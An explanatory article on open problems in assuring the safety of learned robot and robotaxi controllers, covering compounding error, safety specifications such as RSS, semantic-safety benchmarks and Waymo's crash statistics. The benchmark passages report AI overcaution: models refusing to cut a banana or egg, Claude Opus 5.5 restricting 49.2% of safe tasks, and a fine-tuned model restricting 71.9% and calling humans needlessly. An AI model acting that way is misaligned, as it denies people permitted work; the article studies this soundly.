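# Open problems in assuring the safety of learned controllers that act in the physical world

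## What a learned controller is and what it means to assure one

Embodied AI, also called physical AI, is artificial intelligence that uses machine learning to sense the physical world and act in it. Robotaxis are the best-known example, but robot arms and humanoids increasingly qualify too. A learned controller, or policy, is a function that turns sensor readings, and sometimes an instruction in words, into actions. Engineers choose a general form for this function, nearly always a large neural network, rather than writing it rule by rule. A training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a body of data, such as recordings of people driving. Many robots have no learned controller. A welding arm that repeats a programmed path, for example, is a robot but not embodied AI in the usage that *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

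Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that such a machine is acceptably safe, both before it goes into use and for as long as it stays in use. A robotaxi might be safe without anyone being able to show that it is.

The question is already practical. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operates in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026) puts the company's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla's registered autonomous vehicles in Texas rose from 42 in May 2026 to more than 1,500 in November. Manufacturers shipped over 38,000 humanoid robots in the first nine months of 2026, though factories and warehouses still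 use them mostly in pilot projects, according to market research in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

### The closed loop

A learned controller works in a closed loop because each action changes the world, and so changes what the sensors pick up next. When a robotaxi comes up behind a parked van, its cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) take readings. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a design in which a network called the sensor fusion encoder merges these readings over time into objects, their meanings and a numerical summary for later stages. In parallel, a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text, works on the camera pictures and handles scenes that need more interpretation. Waymo (2026) describes the encoder as a fast path for real-time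 control and the vision-language model as a slow path for deliberate reasoning. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows another network combining the two to produce a driving action and predictions of what other road users will do. As the car edges out to pass the van, an oncoming driver slows down and a pedestrian beyond the van comes into view, so the next readings describe a scene that the car's own movement has partly created.

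A robot arm goes through the same cycle with different parts. Many arms now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. One such model is Physical Intelligence's π0.7 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which has about 5 billion parameters. It takes in up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "peel vegetables", and computes the next 50 actions together as an "action chunk". The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these actions, then switches to a chunk based on newer images. Most of the company's robots run at 50 actions a second, so a new chunk arrives every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Beneath the network, a simple conventional controller drives each joint towards its commanded position. If the peeler makes a cucumber roll, the next images show its new position, but the network's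 commands don't account for the roll until the next chunk arrives.

That delay can make a robot fail much more often, even when it is short. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how old the camera information is, on average, when the robot acts on it. If the robot executes H actions per chunk and the computation takes L steps, the average age is (H − 1)/2 + L steps. For 25 actions at 50 a second, this is 0.24 seconds even if the computation takes no time. In simulated experiments with targets moving at 10 centimetres a second, adding a delay of 100 milliseconds, in which the target moves one centimetre, reduced success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task but only from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. The networks were the same with and without the added delay. A test score therefore depends on the whole loop, including the computer and the speed of whatever the robot is handling, and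 may not hold if the same controller runs on a slower chip.

Errors can also compound. Many controllers learn by imitation, that is, from recordings of an expert doing the task. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, explain that a small mistake moves the robot into a state the expert would rarely have reached. The recordings contain few examples of such states, so the controller makes a larger mistake there. A 1-millimetre deviation that grew by a tenth at every decision would be about 12 centimetres after fifty decisions.

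This is the compounding error problem, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that it can be as bad as the arithmetic suggests. The state x(t) and action u(t) at step t determine the next state, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and the learner does not know f. The theorem compares the imitator's error on the expert's recordings with how much worse things go when the imitator is in control for H steps. For some tasks, the error in control is at least exp(Ω(H)) times the best achievable error on the recordings, so the ratio grows exponentially with the number of steps. This holds even when the physical system is stable, so that disturbances die away by themselves, and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The proof constructs two possible worlds, each with its own expert, that cannot be distinguished using the recordings.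 Copying the expert closely enough to score well on the data destabilises one of the two.

This is a worst-case result, and it covers imitators that are themselves smooth and essentially deterministic. Executing actions in chunks avoided the worst case in the team's simulations, and sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. If the physical system is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid it. Zeng and colleagues found that compounding error was the lesser reason why chunks help in practice. Human demonstrators act partly on memory, which a controller that receives only the last frame or two cannot copy. Once the controllers were given a long enough history, the ones that replanned most often did best. How badly errors compound in a particular robot therefore has to be measured, and a low error on recorded data does not by itself give any assurance about the closed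 loop.

### Classical safety engineering

Engineers have assured dangerous machines for decades, and with great success. On 2022 figures a person could take a commercial jet flight every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) works out. The process behind such numbers starts by finding the hazards, all the ways in which the machine could do harm. Engineers then rate the risk of each, which depends on how often the harm would occur and how severe it would be. What level counts as tolerable is a social decision and differs between, say, a passenger jet and a military one. (What "safe" should mean for a learned controller is a dispute of its own.)

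For each hazard whose risk is too high, engineers write a requirement that states what the machine must or must not do. More serious hazards lead to stricter requirements. A common scale of safety integrity levels runs from 1, which might suit a traffic light, to 4, for the flight controls of an airliner. The engineers design and build the machine to meet the requirements and check each one by test or analysis. Finally, they write a safety case, a document that sets out the argument and evidence that the residual risk, which remains after all the safety measures, is tolerable.

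Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety since the 1990s, gives an example of how this goes wrong in *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an interview on the Embedded podcast. Some rental scooters braked so abruptly that they threw their riders. Koopman does not remember the cause, but he guesses that the designers required the scooter to stop when the rider had not paid or was braking, and never required it to avoid stopping too sharply at speed. Nobody would then have tested for sharp stops, and a glitch in the payment system could have locked the wheel even though the braking software met all its requirements. Code without defects can still be dangerous if someone missed a hazard. A brake too weak to throw anyone would fix the problem without changing the software.

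### What training from data breaks

The scooter's missing requirement is easy to add. A programmer writes a limit on deceleration into the code, and an auditor can point to the lines that enforce it. In a network with 5 billion parameters, no line of code corresponds to any requirement. Training reduces an overall measure of error rather than implementing a specification, and the National Academies committee found that established safeguards against software faults are generally incompatible with technology built this way. Nobody can yet inspect a large network's parameters for gaps the way one reviews a program.

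Engineers can enforce a limit on force or speed outside the network, as with the weak brake, and this works well. Doing the same for "give way to pedestrians" leaves most of the problem unsolved, because whatever enforces the rule has to recognise pedestrians, and that takes another learned component, which also has to be assured.

Learned controllers are hard to check because their input space is so large. Four camera images at the resolution π0.7 uses contain about 2.4 million colour values, and the network receives new images several times a second. Testers of ordinary software divide the possible inputs into classes and try some from each. There is no agreed way to divide images into classes, because almost every image is far from every other when they are compared pixel by pixel. It is hard even to define when the training data covers a new image.

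Developers usually respond by restricting the system to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions they designed it for, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. Robotaxi developers aim for Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means driving without human help inside such a domain, whereas Level 5 would mean driving anywhere. A domain of dry motorways in daylight removes snow and darkness from the safety argument, but there could still be a ladder in the middle lane. The ODD limits conditions that people have names for, and the network's inputs also vary in countless ways that have no name. The car also has to detect when it is about to leave the domain, which itself depends on perception.

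Error rates are also high. On a standard benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, a 5% error rate counts as excellent, and the committee compares this with failure rates below one in a billion (10⁻⁹) for critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since a misread image does not necessarily cause a crash and a car has many frames in which to detect the same pedestrian. But errors in successive frames tend to be correlated, and few people would expect more training data alone to close a gap of seven orders of magnitude.

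In older machines, a pilot or driver could catch some of the faults that assurance missed. A driverless taxi has no driver to do this, and putting a human supervisor back in the car helps less than it seems to, because people pay less attention as the automation they watch gets better. Koopman says in the Embedded interview that a person whose car has stopped at a thousand red lights is not ready for the one where it doesn't stop.

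### Malfunctions, insufficiencies and attacks

Engineers distinguish between two ways a machine can become dangerous without anyone intending it. In a malfunction, something breaks or departs from its design, as when a bolt shears or a chip fails. In an insufficiency, every part works as built, but the machine behaves dangerously because the situation exceeds what it can handle or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Carmakers use the standard ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficiencies. Texas Public Radio reported that Waymo recalled vehicles in May 2026 after floodwater washed one of its cars off a road in San Antonio. If every sensor and brake on that car was working, the accident resulted from an insufficiency.

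Malfunctions and insufficiencies need different remedies. A standard defence against a failing chip is to run the same program on two processors and compare the answers. But two copies of a network that has never learned to recognise deep water will agree, so the comparison will not reveal the failure. Because some rate of error is normal for a learned component, its characteristic failures are insufficiencies, while much of older engineering practice was developed to deal with malfunctions.

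Both belong to safety, which traditionally deals with accidents, while security deals with deliberate attacks. An attacker might fire laser pulses at a lidar to hide an obstacle, or change an image imperceptibly so that a network classifies a school bus as an ostrich. Feng and colleagues include both accidents and attacks in one broad definition of safety, pointing out that they can have the same consequences. An unlucky reflection, for example, can cause the same lidar error as an attacker's laser. There is still good reason to separate them when estimating risk. A reflection might fool the lidar only once in ten million trips by accident, but if somebody learns to produce it on purpose, its past frequency no longer predicts how often it will happen.

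### Four kinds of expertise and four sources of difficulty

Koopman told a conference in June 2026 that anyone working on embodied AI needs a basic understanding of safety engineering, cybersecurity engineering, machine learning and human-computer interaction (James 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). He complained of a "big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". The scooter illustrates his objection, since it could have passed every test its makers thought to write. He was presenting his own book on the subject, so his emphasis is unsurprising, but the National Academies committee reached a similar view of two of the four fields, machine learning and safety engineering. Its central finding was that they have different methods, standards and cultures, and it saw minimal contact between them.

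*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026), by a group of researchers who met at the large AI conference AAAI 2026, traces the difficulty of assurance to four sources. The first is uncertainty, because perception is imperfect. The second is human interaction, because people near the machine behave unpredictably. The third is dynamic environments, which bring conditions in which learned components fail. The fourth is emergent behaviour between modules, when perception, reasoning, planning and control each do something defensible but the combination is dangerous. The list omits attacks, which is a gap if Koopman is right about the expertise the work needs.

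The group proposes combining testing in systematically chosen scenarios, mathematical proof carried out module by module, and monitoring during operation with a safe fallback. They consider none of these enough alone, and think what monitors find in service should inform the tests and proofs. They also propose a shared symbolic description of the scene, such as a graph of the objects present and their relations, which all three methods could use. This is a research programme, so it has no results of its own to evaluate. Its weak point is probably the learned component that would have to build the graph from sensor readings. If that component omits a pedestrian, the car could hit her even if a proof about the graph is valid.

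## Saying what safe behaviour is

Someone has to state what counts as safe before anyone can test a learned controller, prove properties of it or monitor it. A specification states the required behaviour precisely enough to test or prove. One line can specify a robot arm's top speed, but there is no agreement on even a general definition of safe behaviour for a robotaxi to guide the specific requirements.

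### Competing definitions

Carmakers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, a risk is unreasonable if society's moral concepts make it unacceptable in the context. ISO 21448 applies the same definition to functional insufficiencies. This leaves the hard question of what society accepts to whoever applies the standard. According to Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), companies in practice assess hazards one at a time and presume that the vehicle is safe once each risk looks reasonable. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to add the risks together. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding them and also counts damage to property and the environment, but it lets whoever writes each safety case decide what "safe" means for that vehicle.

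Positive risk balance replaces the moral judgement with a comparison, requiring the machine to cause less harm than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission proposed it in 2017 alongside other conditions, and Waymo and Cruise made it the main criterion in their public statements about safety.

The argument for measuring safety by net harm is strong. If a fleet of robotaxis would halve road deaths, keeping it off the road for any other reason means people die who would have lived. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so a lower total probably makes nearly everyone safer. With a single total, a company also can't excuse a high death toll by pointing to the rules its cars obeyed.

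The right baseline for the comparison is not obvious, though. The average for human drivers includes drunk drivers and people driving old cars through snow, so a new car on streets its developer has chosen could beat it without driving well. It is also unclear how large the improvement should be. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, assumed that society would want a thousandfold reduction, from about one death per million hours of driving to one per billion.

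Koopman and his co-author, the law professor William Widen, raise a different objection, which would hold even with a perfect baseline. They imagine automation that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. For example, annual deaths might fall from 1,000 to 500 while pedestrian deaths rise from 200 to 400. Far fewer people would die overall, but 200 more pedestrians would die each year so that people in cars could be safer, and the pedestrians would not have agreed to the added risk.

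Other examples come from San Francisco, where emergency responders reported 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work. The fire department later raised the count to 74. Often the car had stopped because it could not handle the situation, which made a crash less likely but left a fire engine waiting behind it. Nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents had harmed a person, so a count of injuries would miss them all. Eleven of the 74 happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. That may partly be because the district has many emergencies, but its residents still face the extra delay.

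A measure of net risk could in principle include the harm from delaying fire engines. But that requires estimating how many more people die when a fire engine is delayed by a minute, which is much harder than agreeing on a rule that robotaxis must pull out of the way of a fire engine with its siren on. Including delays also would not resolve the problem with pedestrians, since net risk already includes harm to them.

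Koopman and Widen therefore propose that a system is acceptably safe when a safety case shows that it meets *all* its safety constraints. A constraint is any limit that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Constraints can include positive risk balance, a cap on risk to a particular group, or a duty to obey traffic law. One carmaker programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, and had to recall it. Koopman and Widen argue that the public would be unlikely to accept a machine that breaks the law by design, even if a study found that rolling through prevented rear-end collisions.

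Under this definition, a car that fails one constraint out of fifty is unacceptable even if it would save many lives, and much depends on who gets to add constraints. Constraints can also conflict, as when a car can only make room for an ambulance by breaking an ordinary traffic rule. Still, the objection to positive risk balance as the *sole* criterion seems right, and constraints are easier to test. Showing that a fleet kills fewer people than human drivers takes an enormous amount of driving, whereas a developer can stage the approach of a fire engine on a test track.

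### A rule that fits on one line

Some constraints are precise enough for a mathematical proof. The best known come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology. They began by ruling out the obvious specification, "never be in a crash". A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing to stop its neighbours from steering into it. RSS requires instead that the car never cause a crash, and turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules:

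- Do not hit someone from behind.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, on a single lane, the minimum safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the follower's speed, w the lead car's speed and ρ the follower's reaction time. The follower may accelerate at up to a while it reacts, and is then sure to brake at b or harder. The lead car brakes at B at most. The first two terms give the distance the follower covers while reacting, on the pessimistic assumption that it is speeding up the whole time. The third is its stopping distance from the speed it has then reached. The lead car also travels some way before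 it stops, and the last term subtracts that distance.

A car following another at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration of up to 3 m/s² during that time, can cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 m/s before it brakes. The lead car, braking at up to 8 m/s², can stop in 25 metres. If the follower is sure to brake at 4 m/s², it needs another 57.8 metres to stop, so the safe gap is about 43 metres. At 6 m/s² it needs only 38.5 metres, and the safe gap falls to about 24 metres.

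The proof first shows that when the follower brakes less hard than the lead car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so only those two moments need checking. It then uses induction over time. A car that starts at a safe distance can drive in any way until the gap becomes unsafe. It must then make what RSS calls the proper response, which is to brake at b or harder once the reaction time is over, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. No collision can happen during that response, and the same argument then applies again from a safe state.

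*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies formal verification to RSS, treats the rule as an envelope around the controller. Inside the envelope, the car may accelerate or brake in any way its physical limits allow. Hasuo (2022) writes in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is less about how to drive safely than about breaking safety down into concrete, checkable conditions. This suits learned controllers because the rule applies in the same way whether a network or a hand-written program sets the acceleration.

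The theorem guarantees safety only if its assumptions about the world are true. Suppose a car keeps the 24-metre gap because its makers assumed braking of 6 m/s², but on worn tyres it manages only 4. In the worst case allowed for above, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 12 m/s, or 45 km/h. If the follower is on a patch of ice and can brake at only 2 m/s² while the lead car is on dry road, the safe gap is about 101 metres. The follower also cannot know exactly how hard the car ahead can brake. It would be safest to assume that the car ahead could stop instantly, but a follower braking at 4 m/s² would then need a gap of 68 metres, and a robotaxi that left that much space in city traffic would hold everyone up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the assumed braking values, because they define what one driver may reasonably assume about another.

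*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) makes the same point. Safe distances on an icy hill and on flat, dry pavement differ so much that a car that always kept the worst-case distance would have few buyers. The paper suggests dividing the operating conditions into small, strictly bounded regions and proving safety within each. The car then has to identify which region it is in, so it may be a learned component that determines which proof applies. Perception also has to supply the distances and speeds in the formula, since nobody knows how to state the rule in terms of raw camera pixels.

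Koopman and Widen want a specification to cover more than collisions. A robotaxi that stalled across the exit of a fire station would break none of the five rules.

### Harm that depends on context

A household robot needs rules that go beyond limits on its movement. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) quotes the roboticist George Pappas's example that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The arm could move identically in both cases, so no limit on speed, force or joint angle would prevent the second while allowing the first.

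The common-sense constraints that a robot should respect are hard to list exhaustively. A rule against pouring hot liquid onto skin would not cover a mug that a toddler is about to grab, or a full glass of milk that a humanoid puts down on a tilted table, a case described in *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025). *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term semantic safety for such constraints. Its examples include keeping soft toys off hot stoves and not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

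The alternative is one general rule, such as "do not harm people". Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics is roughly this rule, and a robot that followed it literally might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery requires cutting the patient. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to search for such cases automatically. The model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats. It changed the First Law to a rule about minimising harm, which allows the surgery but leaves the robot to decide which harms outweigh others.

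The team puts rules like these into a "constitution", a text in ordinary language at the start of the model's prompt. They also generated rules from pictures. A model took an ordinary photograph of a home or office and proposed a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw, which an image generator then painted in. The same model wrote instructions that would have good or bad results in the new scene, along with rules to prevent the bad results.

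People can read and edit a constitution more easily than a network's parameters, but a model still has to interpret it. In a live demonstration, one model refused to let a user cut a banana because of a rule to protect fragile items. It also objected to cutting an egg, which it classed as a living thing. The team considers the banana case a failure of common sense and the egg case a moral question on which people disagree.

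### Measuring semantic safety

Even if nobody can write the rules down completely, developers can compare a model's judgements with people's. The ASIMOV benchmark (March 2025) does this, drawing much of its material from the same pictures and from injury reports from about 100 US hospital emergency departments. A typical item describes a situation and an instruction, and the model must judge whether the instruction is undesirable. The score is the share of answers that match human judgement, so the raters' judgements serve as the specification.

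Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% without a constitution and 87.7% with the best one, which was about 300,000 characters long. More rules did not always help, as the score for Asimov's three laws fell from 85.1% to 81.5% after ten rounds of automatic amendment. The long constitutions helped most when the researchers told the model to swap its notions of good and bad but still follow its constitution. The best one then scored 80.9%, against 65.1% for Asimov's laws, presumably because a specific rule relies less on the model's own values.

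The ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tests knowledge of danger separately from the ability to act on it. It has 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a limit on what the robot can do. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The best models of September 2025 averaged 92.3% at picking the most likely injury from a text. The top score for judging how a proposed action would change the risk was 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40 points lower on video than on text.

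Models did worst on the images. For example, a model might be told that its robot can't lift more than 20 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects the robot can safely pick up. Models broke the stated limit in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They had the most trouble with limits on what a gripper can hold, perhaps because web text contains very little about grippers compared with hazards such as poisoning.

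These models are now more than a year old. In July 2026, Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the model that plans a robot's tasks and calls on a separate VLA to perform them. The test measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, can tell if a task is possible, and asks for human help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the company's new planning model beats its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby.

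*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent scores. Its benchmark has 1,092 single-image tasks and 540 tasks that use a sequence of frames. A model must choose one of six responses: go ahead, refuse, ask a question, go ahead under stated constraints, recover from a failure by itself, or hand over to a human. The last two apply only to sequences. An answer counts as correct only if the model chooses the right response, identifies any hazard and proposes a next action that would work. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 56.1% on images and 61.5% on sequences, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% and 57.2%.

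Not all of the errors behind the 56% score were dangerous. On single images, Opus 5.5 never agreed to a harmful goal, and it went ahead in only 4.6% of the cases that called for refusal, a question or constraints. But it put unnecessary restrictions on 49.2% of the tasks that were safe to carry out as they stood. Many other errors came from proposing a next step that would not work. The answer key is also open to dispute. When three further experts relabelled a sample, their majority disagreed with the key on 6% of the single-image tasks.

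Excessive caution is a newer problem. In SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test reviewed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), household agents in a simulator rejected only 5–10% of hazardous instructions. Newer tests use tasks too different for a direct comparison, but recent models are clearly much better at spotting a bad request. ASIMOV-2.0 and *EmbodiSafety* don't show whether a robot would act as safely as its model answers, because the model responds to pictures and text without moving anything. Simulators help only partly, since, as Feng and colleagues point out, resetting one between attempts does not show that a robot can physically recover from a mistake.

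### Training data as an unwritten specification

Nobody writes a specification for much of what a learned controller does. When a controller learns by imitation, its specification is in effect to do what the people in the recordings did in similar situations. If the drivers in the recordings roll through stop signs, a complete stop counts as an error in training. Engineers could find and delete the rolling stop in the recalled cars because someone had programmed it, but a controller that learned the habit from recordings would have no such line of code to delete.

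Gaps in the data matter as much as bad habits. Koopman and Widen give the example of training images with too few people in yellow clothing. The resulting network might not recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or even detect a person at all. The omission is unintentional, and a reviewer could read every written requirement without finding it.

Developers can also use data to specify behaviour deliberately. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on just 200 images, each paired with a physical constraint and a worked chain of reasoning, and penalised it for pointing at forbidden objects. The trained model broke constraints less often than any of the major models they had tested.

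It is hard to know what else the examples have taught. Cui and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 40,000 safety examples. Its score on sequences rose from 13.1% to 27.4%, and it stopped going ahead when it should have held back. But it also restricted 71.9% of the safe tasks in that part of the test, up from 47.4%, and too often called for a human after failures it could have fixed itself, though no one had written a rule telling it to call a human when in doubt. The team found out what behaviour they had specified only by testing the trained model, and would have to test again after every change to the data.

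### Is collision avoidance already solved?

Collision avoidance is close to solved for robot arms in factories. Fences and force limits work whatever the network decides, and industrial standards cover them in detail. They do little to prevent injuries from hot water or a knife, and the model's judgement matters most for hazards like these.

The claim overrates collision avoidance on the road. In one incident that Koopman and Widen collect, a robotaxi following an articulated bus tracked the front half, ignored the rear half and drove into it. The safe-distance formula would not have helped, because the car would have measured the gap to the wrong part of the bus. The two kinds of safety are also hard to separate outside the factory. Another robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine that was crossing on red with its siren on. The result was a collision,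 but the car's mistake was about context, because a green light doesn't give priority over an emergency vehicle.

The model's decisions are also partly guarded. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes layers of semantic, physical and operational safeguards, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese because none is a perfect barrier. Sermanet and colleagues had a second model check dangerous driving commands from a model that an attacker had subverted. With the best constitutions and prompts, the second model caught every dangerous command, but the test covered only seven situations, and some other constitutions did noticeably worse.

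But these guards are also learned models, and they make the kinds of errors that the benchmarks reveal. Developers are also starting to use such models to prevent collisions. Hansen and Xu describe how their planning model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and resumes work once the area is clear, which works only if the model detects the person.

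## What failure-free operation can prove

Once a specification fixes what counts as a failure, a developer can run the machine and count failures. The aim is to estimate the residual risk, which He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define as

residual risk = E[f(x)], with x drawn from P(x; φ, π).

Here x is a scenario, a whole sequence of events such as one taxi trip, and f(x) is 1 if the machine fails in it and 0 otherwise. The symbol φ stands for how the machine behaves, π for how its surroundings behave, and P for how often each scenario occurs given both. The residual risk is the expected failure rate over the scenarios the machine will meet. A robotaxi might fail every time it meets deep floodwater, but this adds little to the residual risk if floods affect one trip in a million.

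### The rule of three

Suppose a machine completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a machine completes n trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The confidence level means that a machine with a higher failure rate would complete all n trials without a failure less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n.

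Driving in the United States results in roughly one death per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse. If one death occurred in that time, the requirement would rise to about 470 million miles. Showing that the fleet's death rate is at most a fifth of the human one would take 1.5 billion miles without a death. For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a threshold of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. Showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying for a single plane.

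By the same arithmetic, a robot that succeeds in all 50 trials could still have a failure rate of 5.8%, or about one in every 17 attempts.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has the largest public record of a learned controller driving without a human at the wheel. Its safety data cover 271.3 million such miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash data come from reports that federal regulators require, and Waymo publishes the list of crashes so that others can repeat the analysis.

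| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals in the last column come from applying the exact Poisson method, which is standard for counts of rare events, to the number of crashes and treating the human rate as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because it is based on only about three crashes, compared with the 58 the benchmark predicts. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, and those that injured cyclists fell by 86%.

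The human benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. It covers only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Waymo weights each area's human crash rate by how much its own cars drive there, since dense districts have more crashes. The weighting matters a lot because the benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

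The company also raises the human benchmark for injury crashes because, by a national estimate, people don't report 32% of them to the police. The intervals don't include the uncertainty in this estimate, but if human drivers had reported every injury crash, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

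Waymo chose this method and its staff co-wrote the papers behind it, so an independent check is valuable. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by insurers, reports one in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Robotaxi companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the counts comparable, IIHS researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard.

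Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% below that of human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure. The judgements were subjective, though at least two of the three authors had to agree on each.

Results varied by city. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The baseline probably explains part of the San Francisco result, because IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area, without weighting for the dense streets where Waymo does most of its driving.

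### Which humans?

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers could be partly due to the drunk drivers and old cars included in the human average. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars with human-driven vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. The reductions were only slightly larger when compared with all human-driven vehicles (88% and 92%), so the age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

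Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Professional drivers are also hard to compare. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used Uber's crash reports in San Francisco and found a human crash rate well below the estimates that two university institutes had prepared for Cruise. Using different drivers, or just different records, can change the human baseline substantially.

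Some critics think the comparison is unfair for other reasons. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's benchmark already excludes freeways, which answers much of this objection. Koopman points out in the same article that the cars drive about half their Californian miles empty, so they have fewer occupants to injure. But airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%.

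### Deaths

Waymo does not give a separate figure for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Its cars were involved in two fatal crashes in their first 127 million miles. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and then another car struck him.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided the miles by the deaths in Zipper's article and got one death per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of one per 80 million. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, whose author discloses being married to a Google employee, objects that the two rates count deaths differently. The national rate counts each death once across all the vehicles on the road, while Raifman's counts the whole death against Waymo even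 when six other vehicles were in the crash.

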